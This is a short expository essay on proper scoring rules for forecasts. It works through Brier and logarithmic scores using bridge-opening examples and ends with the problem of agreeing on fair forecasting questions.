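A forecaster does best on average by stating her real credence. Suppose she is 70 per cent confident that a bridge will open by June. By her own lights, if she says 0.7, her expected score is

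0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

Suppose a forecaster makes a dated forecast and is scored by the squared difference between her stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If she believes the probability is 0.7, her expected score is 0.21 if she says so, 0.30 if she exaggerates and says 1, and 0.25 if she hedges and says 0.5. The score therefore gives her no reason to sound bolder or more cautious than she is, and the date stops her from claiming later that she meant something else.

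Suppose Ann and Beth each forecast whether ten bridges will open on time. Ann gives each bridge a probability of 0.99, and Beth gives each 0.8. Nine of the ten open on time.

- Ann's average score is (9 × 0.01² + 0.99²) / 10 ≈ 0.098.
- Beth's average score is (9 × 0.2² + 0.8²) / 10 = 0.100.

Ann wins narrowly on the Brier score, but Beth wins comfortably on the logarithmic score, another score that rewards honesty. It is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, with the sign reversed so that lower is again better. Ann averages 0.47 and Beth 0.36. The logarithmic penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, whereas the Brier score for a single forecast can't exceed 1. Choosing between the scores therefore requires deciding how bad it is to be almost certain and wrong, and people who drive over bridges may judge that mistake more harshly than people who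 bet on them.

Someone also has to write the questions. Forecasters need to answer the same questions for a comparison to be fair, because it is easier to score well on whether the sun will rise than on whether a government will fall. People with different outlooks may also disagree about which questions test them fairly. An economist who thinks a new tax will do harm might want to forecast unemployment, while her opponent wants to forecast child poverty. If they agree to include both, each of them risks being wrong in public. But many of their differences may concern how much unemployment is worth accepting to reduce child poverty, and no one could ever score an answer to that.
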